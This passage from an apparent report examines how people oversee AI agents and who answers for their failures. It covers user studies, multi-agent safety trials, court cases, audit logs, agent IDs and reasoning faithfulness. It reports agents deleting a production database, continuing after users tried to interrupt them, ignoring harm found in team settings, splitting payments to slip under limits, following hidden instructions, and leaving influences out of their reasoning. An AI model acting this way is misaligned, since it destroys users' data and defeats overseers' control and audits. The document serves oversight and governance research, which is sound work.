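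Skill and time both mattered. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, although the groups had only seven and six people respectively. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. A visible failure seemed to put people on guard, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done a task correctly in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is only suggestive.

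Real defects can be just as easy to miss. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes how an agent from Lovable, a company whose product builds apps, wrote a login check backwards, so it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. The paper reports that more than 170 applications went out with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

Better displays might help people oversee agents, but they can also give false reassurance. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that listed each requirement of a task and linked it to the agent's evidence. Among the 12 participants, those who spotted an error took about 230 seconds on average with the new display, compared with 271 with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 73% to 77%. When people missed an error, their average confidence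 was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. The sample is tiny, but the new display's green ticks could plausibly create false confidence, particularly as they reflected the agent's own mistaken claims.

### Setting limits and stopping the system

A limit that software enforces works as well on an agent's thousandth action as on its first. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* gives this as a reason to set limits before deployment, since continuous review would defeat the purpose of using an agent. However, it is difficult to get people to set these limits.

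Yan asked a separate group to set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent was about to act. When the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went beyond their request. Overall, this group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than people who were asked to approve each action. This shows that people seldom set firm limits, but it is no evidence that such limits fail, since the few "never" rules blocked every action they covered.

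*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that the limits professional developers set depend on the failures they have already met or can imagine. Starting an agent with no access and adding only what its task needs is therefore safer, because nobody has to predict how the agent will fail.

Stopping an agent is the last resort, and it has to happen before the harm is done. At PocketOS, that left nine seconds to act. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* also describes agents that kept running when users tried to interrupt them. A stop control should therefore work without the agent's cooperation, for instance by revoking its credentials. Someone also has to plan for tasks the agent leaves half done. If an officer stops an invoice agent after it has paid a supplier but before it has recorded the payment, the agent may pay again when it restarts.

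### Teams of agents

When there are too few people to supervise agents, one option is to have the agents check one another. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing single agents with teams of nine, in which one agent managed the project and divided the work among eight coders. All the agents in a team ran on the same model. One task was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to choose how to balance them.

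The teams generally gave less weight to safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. Safety tests of a single agent, or of the same team on another task, are therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave.

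Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system and discover that it was harmful. When they discovered harm, they were more likely to ignore it, excuse it or leave it to another agent. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task. On the news task, they consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one of the five models. The link between these behaviours and the outcomes may appear stronger than it is because the AI model that labelled the behaviours knew how each run had ended, although it had to support each label with a quotation.

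Several natural remedies did not reliably help, including a group chat and having agents review each other's work, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap on the sepsis task either. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work and to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. This made the sepsis teams roughly as safe as the single agent. It did nearly as well on the news task, except with Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

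Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and judged success by what a single agent would do, a standard that may be too low for a hospital. But the result gives managers reason to doubt that eight agents approving one another's work amount to eight separate checks.

Agents can still catch many of one another's mistakes. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three real experiments in which a person worked with a team of agents. The person detected only 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by agents other than the team's lead, and between 40% and 55% of all corrections involved more than one agent. The agents often found problems in code and logs, while the person helped by noticing when a result made no physical sense. The officer with ten invoice agents might similarly leave the arithmetic to software and question payments to unfamiliar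 suppliers.

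## Who answers for what an agent does

When nobody stops an agent in time, the people and companies behind it have to explain what happened and pay for the damage, because the agent can do neither. There are usually several of them. If a car rental business lost money because it couldn't look up its bookings while PocketOS's database was down, it could reasonably question five parties.

| Party | What it controlled | What it could have known | What it could reply |
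|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, developer of the model | How the model tends to behave when a task goes wrong | How often the model takes destructive steps in tests | PocketOS decided what the agent could reach |
| Cursor, builder of the scaffold | Which commands could run without approval | Which kinds of command are destructive | The model chose the command, using someone else's token |
| The hosting provider, supplier of the interface | Whether deleting a volume needed confirmation | What the token allowed | The request carried a valid token |
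| PocketOS, the deployer | Where it kept its tokens and backups | That the agent could reach live data, if it had checked | The provider let one call erase everything |
| The person who set the task | The instruction, and whether to watch | That the work concerned a test environment | Nobody asked for a deletion |

PocketOS's founder did blame the provider's interface. The other replies are hypothetical, but all five are at least partly true. A confirmation step, a narrower token or a backup stored elsewhere could have saved the data, and no single party controlled all three.

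Courts in many countries can hold several companies each liable for an entire loss and leave them to divide the bill, so the involvement of five parties doesn't mean that nobody is responsible or that each owes only a fifth. Contracts often set those shares in advance, and software suppliers commonly use contracts to cap what they owe.

### Responsibility gaps, many hands and crumple zones

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because one of them can control the machine or at least predict it. A machine that learns may behave in ways neither could have foreseen. It would then be unfair to blame them, and pointless to blame the machine. Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines or accept this gap in responsibility, and he considered giving them up unrealistic.

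This argument is more convincing about blame than about compensation. A tiger's owner has to pay for a bite even if the owner couldn't predict whom it would bite, because the owner chose to keep the tiger. The argument also depends on how specific the prediction has to be. Anyone could have foreseen that an agent which runs commands would sometimes run a bad one, though probably nobody foresaw the deletion at PocketOS.

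PocketOS better fits an older idea, the "problem of many hands." The political scientist Dennis Thompson described this problem in government in 1980, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in the 1990s. The difficulty here is a gap in how responsibility is assigned. It would exist even if the software were completely predictable, and the parties can reduce it by agreeing in advance who must check what.

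Sometimes people blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares that person to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, where public attention focused on the errors the pilots made after the autopilot disconnected.

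An officer who approves an invoice agent's payments is in a similar position, having signed every payment, including the fraudulent ones. If the company disciplined the officer for missing one bad payment among hundreds, it would be punishing the kind of lapse that most of Anthropic's testers made. Whoever designed the approval process would also have little reason to change it.

### Treating an agent like an employee

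*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) approaches the problem through economics and the common law of agency. In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent) who has better information or different aims. The principal then bears "agency costs", which include the losses these differences cause and the cost of monitoring the agent. The common law of agency sets out what people who act for others, such as employees and lawyers, owe to those they act for.

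Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months, starting with $100,000. The user doesn't say which products to sell, whom to target or what marketing is acceptable. A human agent given this instruction would have to interpret it as the principal would reasonably want, and sometimes ask for clarification. These duties come from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US common law. The agent must also disclose important facts and act loyally. A shopping agent that favoured its developer's business partners would breach the duty of loyalty.

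This is a sensible specification for how an AI agent should behave, but it works less well as a way to hold anyone to account, because the usual remedies assume a human. Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that act very fast, at great scale and for reasons nobody can interpret. An employer can't discipline an AI agent by withholding a bonus, for example, because the agent isn't paid. The duty to disclose covers what an agent knows or should know, but researchers can't yet reliably establish what a model "knows" or whether it reports this accurately.

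When an AI agent does an employee's job, someone outside the company who is harmed also has one fewer party to sue. If a delivery driver hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian can usually sue both the driver and the employer. If a company's AI agent causes the harm, the pedestrian can sue only the company or its suppliers, because the agent has no assets and no legal standing.

It can also be unclear who the principal is. A human employee normally has one employer, but the invoice agent follows its developer's training, the deployer's standing instructions and the officer's request at the same time. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026), a review of 21 papers, also points out that analysis based on agency law leaves out civil-law systems. Most EU countries have such systems.

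The comparison works better when the legal "agent" is a company, because a software supplier can consent to act for a customer and a court can order the supplier to pay.

### How responsibility moves with capability and permission

Suppose an officer tells the invoice agent to pay a named supplier $4,000, and it does. If the supplier turns out to be a fraud, the officer answers for the payment, because the officer chose it.

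The company then lets the agent pay any invoice under $5,000 without asking. A fraudster sends 30 invoices for $4,900 each, and the agent pays all of them. Every payment is within the limit, but the company loses $147,000. The officer never saw the invoices, but whoever designed the limit can explain why it applied to single payments and why there was no daily cap.

Later, the company asks the agent to "manage supplier spending" and lets it negotiate contracts and delegate work to other agents. If the agent drops a reliable supplier and a factory runs out of parts, the failure may not be traceable to a faulty limit. The senior managers who gave the agent that authority have to justify their decision. ExxonMobil's levels of allowed autonomy would record much of this progression, but they don't specify who is accountable.

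Responsibility can also shift when an agent's capabilities change but its permissions stay the same. If the agent finds a password to the company's main account, responsibility depends on who left it there. If a new version of the model can bypass a restriction that stopped the old one, the provider is best placed to discover this because it can test the model before any customer has it. Providers should therefore carry more of the responsibility as models improve, at least for abilities that customers have no practical way to test.

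None of this protects a user who deliberately tells an agent to do harm. The party best able to explain a failure may also not be the one who is legally liable for it, and courts have so far ruled differently in different settings.

### The deployer: Moffatt v. Air Canada

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounted fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot wrongly replied that travellers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, though its reply linked to a page with the correct policy. When Air Canada refused the discount, Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

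Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site over another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

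The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave advice. But there seems little reason for a company to escape liability because its system issued a wrong refund rather than giving wrong advice about one. The UK's data protection regulator takes a similar view of organisations whose agents handle personal data.

### The supplier: Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with software from Workday, and every one rejected him. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection within an hour. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

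US discrimination law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was its customers' agent. She wrote that employers can't escape liability by delegating functions such as hiring to a third party. Mobley alleged that Workday's software went beyond applying the employers' criteria by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

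The legal agent in this theory is Workday, not its software. Agency normally requires that the principal can control the agent. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, explains that this requirement fits opaque AI badly because employers can't inspect the scoring rules or supervise them as they run. Chang argues that a right to control is enough, even if nobody uses it. Workday's customers can end the contract, reconfigure or disable features, audit results and overrule individual decisions.

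The power to overrule decisions is real control, but the right to end a contract shows little control by itself, because anyone who hires an independent contractor has it. Chang's other distinction seems more useful. Under it, a supplier should be answerable if its product takes a substantial part in the decision, but not if it only provides a database. Suppliers of agents would then be more likely to be held answerable as their products decide more.

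The case has since moved further towards holding Workday directly responsible. In June 2026 Judge Lin also let claims under California's employment law proceed. According to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, she held that Workday's liability under that law doesn't depend on its customers' liability, because the company answers for its own part in the decisions. In July she refused to let Workday appeal midway through the case, according to Law360.

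Workday's defence is much like the replies in the PocketOS table. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on November 10 Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Two companies built the three disputed features, and each customer chooses whether to switch them on. Workday has asked the court to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who joined the age claim. The hearing is set for March 9, 2027 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). Almost four years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether the software discriminated.

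### The user: Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. The assistant depends on both the user's directions and instructions from Perplexity's servers, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that such products weren't welcome in its store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it, and in November 2025 Amazon sued under federal and Californian anti-hacking laws.

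In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she saw "strong evidence" of unauthorised access because Perplexity had continued after Amazon's formal demand to stop. At the appeal hearing, one judge suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter. Another asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to Stockopedia.

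On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set the order aside. It concluded that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The user, not Perplexity, had therefore accessed Amazon's computers, and Perplexity probably hadn't broken the anti-hacking laws.

The judges limited their conclusion to "access" under those laws and to the facts before them. They left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. They also noted that Amazon can still restrict its customers through its terms of service. Perplexity's success may therefore leave its users legally exposed, including someone who only asked an assistant to buy shampoo. Eric Goldman, whose blog published McCarthy's article,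 adds that courts may now examine what a provider does to help its users, and treat the provider as the actor if its help exceeds a limit that nobody has yet defined.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and lost again on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, it filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Amazon had also begun to block Meta's assistant, Muse, which it accuses of not identifying itself.

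The rulings on Workday and Perplexity are consistent, because discrimination law explicitly covers agents and liability under the anti-hacking laws depends on who accessed a computer. But the rulings give a company that sells its product as an independent worker an awkward incentive to call it a mere tool in court.

### Statutes on autonomy and defective products

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims since October, according to Mills.

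The Californian rule stops defendants from blaming the agent, but they can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was more at fault. If the rule applied to the PocketOS incident, Cursor couldn't avoid liability by arguing that the agent chose the command by itself, but it could still blame Anthropic, the hosting provider or PocketOS.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with that argument more directly. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. Software, including AI, counts as a product. An injured person has to show a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Companies that substantially modify a product can also be liable, as can suppliers of defective components, which could include the developer of a model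 inside someone else's agent. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them.

The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely.

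However, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data they don't use professionally. Someone whose agent deleted their family photographs might have a claim. PocketOS and its business customers would not, and neither would a person who had only lost money or a job opportunity. A deployer that only uses a product isn't its manufacturer, so claims against the deployer depend on other law. The EU proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier but has withdrawn it, as Medsker and Virmani note in *The accountability vacuum* (2026).

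### Does existing law already have the answer?

Chang and others think existing law reaches further than defendants admit. The legal meaning of "agent" comes from statutes and common law, so it still applies even though the US employment regulator withdrew its AI guidance in 2025. Moffatt's case needed no new law either. On this view, the priority is to enforce existing rules, and talk of a responsibility gap mostly helps companies that want to avoid responsibility.

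Medsker and Virmani support part of this argument, although they believe agents do create an "accountability vacuum". They object that calling a system "autonomous" hides human decisions. When an agent deletes a database, people have set its permissions, designed its training and authorised its deployment. But they also argue that no one controls the whole chain of causes, that agents act faster than people can intervene, and that laws are written for human decisions taken one after another.

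Mohanty (2026) takes a position between the two in *Governing AI Agents*, a working paper with the same title as Kolt's article. Mohanty argues that existing rules will cover many cases, but that no settled framework divides liability among the companies that build, supply and use an agent. The Ninth Circuit likewise found "little to no" case law on assigning responsibility for agents.

The cases so far suggest that existing law works best where liability doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. Judge Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but allowed those based on unequal effects, which don't require intent. Fraud is harder to address because it normally does require intent. If a sales agent invents a safety certificate to close a deal, and neither its provider nor its deployer meant it to lie, a customer may struggle to show that anyone intended the deception. The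 customer could still seek compensation for breach of contract or negligent misrepresentation, but the penalties that deter deliberate fraud might not apply.

Liability for negligence is also uncertain, because nobody knows what precautions a court will expect of a careful deployer. Judges may work this out gradually, and California's November lawsuit against OpenAI over a break-in by the company's agents could help. But Mobley's case shows how long this can take. A small business that lost two days' bookings is also unlikely to sue five companies to find out which was careless.

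It seems that someone can usually be held liable under existing law, and that companies shouldn't expect to escape liability by blaming the agent. How suppliers and deployers should share the loss is much less settled, and some victims of purely financial harm may have no practical remedy. New rules would help most on those two points.

Applying even a clear rule requires knowing the facts. The law already covers the person who ran the OpenClaw agent that attacked a software maintainer, but nobody could identify that person. Amazon now accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that was contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers. If responsibility rests on whether the user or the provider took a particular step, the outcome may depend on who kept the logs.

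## Records, identity and disclosure: what outsiders can check

When the parties to a failure blame one another, a court or regulator has to reconstruct what the agent did, often from records that one of those parties kept. Nian and colleagues argue that an auditor needs to establish what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy.

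Logs can easily omit context that an auditor needs. In one example, an agent emails out confidential customer data. The log might show that the agent read the customer records and then sent the email, but not that a policy check had blocked an earlier draft, that the agent had reworded it and that a person had approved the new version. An auditor who can't see those steps can't tell a routine email from an attempt to get round the rule.

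### One log entry

Suppose a finance agent asks a payment agent to pay a supplier $4,900. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample format for logging calls between agents. For this payment, the main fields might read:

- **Time:** 10:42 on November 12, 2026
- **Job:** weekly invoices, task 88
- **Calling agent:** finance agent
- **Agent called:** payment agent
- **Skill:** send payment
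- **Authorised scope:** payments under $5,000
- **Outcome:** completed in 640 milliseconds, no error

This is a reasonable record of one agent calling another, but it omits most of what someone investigating a disputed payment would need.

| Missing field | What it might contain | Question left unanswered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Person and instruction | An officer's request to "pay this week's invoices" | Who authorised the work, and for what purpose? |
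| Approval | None, because the amount was under $5,000 | Did anyone have to approve the payment, and did they? |
| Versions | The releases of the model and scaffold in use | Did a recent update cause the fault? |
| Material read | Invoice 3071 and an email from the supplier | Did a false invoice or a hidden instruction prompt the payment? |
| Tool call | A bank transfer of $4,900 to a particular account | How much went to whom? |
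| Earlier attempts | A $9,800 transfer that the software blocked at 10:41 | Did the agent split a payment to stay under the limit? |
| Further delegation | A request to a third agent to look up the account number | Did another agent supply the wrong details? |
| Result | The bank's confirmation | Did the money move, or did the agent only report that it had? |

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends logging many of these fields, and warns that links between what an agent read and what it later did are among the most resource-intensive to record and search. Surprisingly, its list omits the versions of the model and scaffold, even though the same request can produce different behaviour after an update.

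The record also has to include the permissions that applied when the agent acted. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) argues that a reviewer should be able to judge each action without consulting the live system. If the company had since lowered the limit to $1,000, an auditor who checked today's settings would wrongly conclude that the payment broke the rules.

### Activity logs

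The company that deploys an agent can usually record all its inputs and outputs. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explains that a tool's supplier sees only the requests to its own service but has better information about what the tool then did. In the payment case, the company could record the invoice and the bank could record the transfer. Comparing the two is a useful check because the company can't edit the bank's records.

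A company can also make its own log harder to alter. Nian and colleagues grade this protection from 0, where anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed, to 3, where digital signatures let a third party verify the log. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At level 2, each entry contains a hash of the previous entry, a short code that changes if the data changes. If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. But a company that controls the whole log could rewrite it and recalculate every hash, and if it also holds the signing key, it could sign the new version too. An outsider is better protected if someone outside the company keeps a copy of the latest hash.

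An unaltered log shows what the system recorded, which may be less than what the agent did. At PocketOS, a log of the coding agent's commands would have shown the call that erased the storage volume, but it might not have shown that the backups were on that volume.

Investigators can sometimes recover part of a missing record. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text as the agent writes it. In teams of four to six agents, it attributed 82–87% of the text to the right agent without conventional logs. In a harder test that removed all agent identifiers, it correctly attributed only 22–24%. The method can't show whether anyone followed a policy, and it works only if someone installed it before the incident.

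Detailed logs greatly reduce privacy. If an agent handles someone's email, shopping and medical appointments, its log records much of that person's daily life. Chan and colleagues suggest recording less for low-risk work, and giving investigators identifiable records only when they can show a compelling need. This conflicts with another of their aims, tracing harms that appear long after an agent has finished. Investigators may need detailed logs from years earlier, which a company won't have if it deletes them within days to protect privacy.

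### Agent identifiers

Logs are of little use to an outsider who doesn't know whose logs to request. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose giving an ID to each instance of an AI system (roughly, each separate chat session or run). The ID would contain a unique code and information such as the deployer's name, safety documents and past incidents. They compare the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one aircraft and lets people look up its maintenance history.

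Chan and colleagues illustrate the use of agent IDs with a user who tells an agent to run a phone scam. The agent creates several other agents through different deployers to make the calls. Each one gives the telephone company an ID linked to the original agent's, and the company stores it with the call record. When victims complain, the police use the IDs to find the deployers, obtain a warrant for their logs and follow the links back to the user. Chan and colleagues accept that the police might also find the user by tracing internet addresses, so the IDs may only save time.

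An attacker might alter an agent's ID in transit, invent one and attribute it to a reputable deployer, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encryption and digital signatures can help prevent all three, but they don't show that the information in the ID is accurate. For example, a deployer might link to an outdated safety document.

The larger problem is that people can run agents on their own computers, with no deployer to issue an ID. The unidentified person behind the OpenClaw agent that attacked a software maintainer would have had little reason to give it one voluntarily. The site where the agent submitted its code could have required an ID, but Chan and colleagues recommend requiring IDs mainly for consequential services, such as making large payments or contacting people. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says it is too early to know whether agent identity schemes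 will work at scale.

An agent's ID can threaten its user's privacy even if it doesn't name the user. Websites could use the ID to track a long-running agent from site to site, much as they track people with cookies, and a government could force a deployer to reveal whose agent it was. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users.

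### Signed web requests

A more limited form of identification is already in use on the web. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe it in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It works as follows:

1. The agent's provider creates a pair of linked keys. It keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address.
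2. The agent uses the secret key to sign each request it sends to a website, and includes the address of the public key.
3. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature.

A valid signature proves that someone holding the provider's secret key signed the parts of the request it covers. Meunier and Major say it doesn't prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether a user authorised the request.

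An agent's signature may not prove what the agent asked for. The draft lets an agent sign little more than the website's name and the time. Anyone who intercepted a request signed this way could attach its signature to a different request to the same site until the signature expired, and the recommended limit is 24 hours. Agents can also sign the page address and the contents of the request, but the draft doesn't require this. A shop that wanted to prove that an agent had placed a particular order would need both to be signed.

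The draft also has no way to revoke a stolen key immediately. The provider can remove the key from its list, but websites may keep accepting it until they next refresh their copies of the list.

Signing is voluntary, so it would help Amazon recognise shopping assistants only if their providers agreed to sign. It poses little risk to users' privacy as long as each key belongs to a company or a service, as the draft advises. If a provider gave every user a separate key, websites could track users individually.

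### Delegation records

An agent may work for several people at once. Suppose Ana asks a company's agent to summarise a contract, while Ben asks it to message the supplier about a late delivery. The log shows that the agent read the contract and then sent the supplier a message quoting a confidential price, but not whether it sent the message for Ana's task or Ben's.

Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove that ordinary logs can't settle this. If no field records which request each action belongs to, two different ways of assigning the actions produce exactly the same log. (The six-action example they give doesn't work, because its two assignments are identical, but the proof doesn't depend on it.)

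Their solution puts a gateway between the agent and its tools to label each action with a delegation number as it happens. If the agent passes work to another agent, the new delegation gets its own number and a link to the original. An auditor can then retrieve all the actions that followed from Ben's request. A session number wouldn't be enough, because one request may lead to several sessions when an agent retries a task or brings in other agents.

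These records show whose authority an agent was using, but that person may not be at fault for the result. If a hidden instruction in the supplier's file caused the message, the message would still appear under Ben's delegation, and a careless investigator might blame him. The gateway doesn't need to store prompts or the contents of files, which makes it less intrusive than a full log. But it gives an employer a list of everything each employee's agents opened or shared.

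The records are harder to connect when agents belong to different organisations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* assigns the job of connecting records to whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents. When a buyer's agent negotiates directly with a seller's, there may be no such party, and so no one assigned to the job.

### Incident reports

IDs would also make it easier to combine reports from different places. In another of Chan and colleagues' examples, a malfunctioning agent spams several websites. Each site can block the agent, but only the deployer can stop it everywhere. The sites send the agent's ID to the deployer, which sees that the reports concern the same agent, investigates, and may shut it down.

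An incident report shows that somebody noticed a problem, but it may be wrong about the cause, and harm that nobody notices goes unreported. A deployer may have a long list of incidents because it is unusually honest or has many customers. Publishing when an agent acted and what it did may identify its user, so a public database would need to contain less detail than the report an investigator receives.

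### Reasoning as evidence

None of these records shows why an agent acted. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the Singapore Consensus recommends logging it, including rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced the agent's decisions. An auditor might hope to learn from this log whether the payment agent had mistaken a false invoice for a real one.

A model's written reasoning may be an incomplete record of how it reached an answer. In 2025, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* reported a test in which researchers gave models questions with hints to the answers. When the models used a hint, their reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time on average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Both rates were lower on harder questions.

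Dhoot, in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, found that 11 models often left simple hints out of their reasoning but rarely used complex hints, which took some computation, without showing it. This is compatible with the 2025 finding about harder questions, because a hard question can come with a hint that is easy to use, such as the answer itself. Reasoning therefore seems most informative when the model needs it to do the task. This doesn't help much in the payment case, because following an instruction to use a different account number takes hardly any thought.

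*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (August 2026) tested 15 open-weight models by giving them information about a preference, either in the user's message or through a tool. Every model was more likely to follow the preference without acknowledging it when the information came through a tool. Asking models to name their sources narrowed the difference for seven of them, though sometimes only because they acknowledged the user's messages less often. The Singapore Consensus calls for logging the influence of retrieved information. Because agents get much of their information through tools, this may be among the least reliable parts of the log.

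Models can also credit information they didn't use. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) counts this as a false attribution, and a failure to mention influential information as an omission. The paper's score is 1 minus the average of the two rates. A model that always claimed to have used everything would score only 0.5, because it would have no omissions but a false attribution rate of 100%. A model that never named a source would also score 0.5.

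*Monitoring Monitorability*, from OpenAI, argues that a model's reasoning can be useful for spotting misbehaviour even if it isn't a complete account of how the model reached its decision. OpenAI finds its models' reasoning generally easy to monitor today, but warns that this may change. The argument is sound for monitoring, where a suspicious sentence only has to prompt a closer look, but an auditor deciding who should pay for a loss needs stronger evidence. A trace containing a plan to split a payment to avoid the limit is strong evidence against the agent, particularly if the tool calls match, but the absence of any mention of the limit is only weak evidence that it played no part. A better test would be to rerun the agent several times with and without the suspect invoice, but this requires a record of the versions used and everything else the agent had read.

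### What companies disclose

Outsiders who can't obtain an agent's records have to rely on what its developer publishes. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) documents 30 prominent agents: 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for building business agents. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public information and invited the companies to correct the results. Developers gave substantive comments on only four agents.

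No information was found for 227 of the 1,350 fields. Of these blanks, 135 were among the 240 entries for the eight fields on safety, evaluation and impact. In those eight fields, 66% of entries were blank for business platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat applications. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight.

| Finding | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Has a system card (a safety report) specific to the agent | 4 |
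| Publishes no internal safety results | 25 |
| No information found on third-party testing | 23 |
| No documented default of disclosing that it is an AI | 21 |
| Has a documented way to pause or stop it | 20 |
| Runs autonomously with no documented way to stop it | 4 |
| Makes its web traffic look like an ordinary browser's | 6 |
| Signs its web requests | 1 |

The four agents with system cards are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That count may be too high. The entry for Claude Code cites the card for the underlying model, Opus 4.5, which has a section on misuse by agents. Elsewhere, Staufer and colleagues say that only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have dedicated cards.

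Browser agents were among the most autonomous, at L4 to L5 on the scale of user roles. Two of the five browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no easy way to intervene once a task had started. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation specific to Comet. Business agents could also reach L5 once a company set them to start automatically.

These figures measure disclosure, and a company may do more than it discloses. Staufer and colleagues write "none found" when they found no information and "none" when they confirmed that something didn't exist. They didn't test the agents, so the four without a documented stop control may have one, and documented controls may not work. They also searched mainly in English and Mandarin, and excluded agents that companies use only internally. But a customer choosing an agent has much the same public information, and can't rely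 on unpublished safety tests.

The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), reported a published safety policy for 13 of 67 systems and external safety evaluations for six. In the new edition, 15 of 30 agents refer to a safety framework and three have documented third-party testing. The rise in safety policies may come largely from a change in selection, since the first edition included 18 academic projects, while the second selected widely used products, many from large companies.

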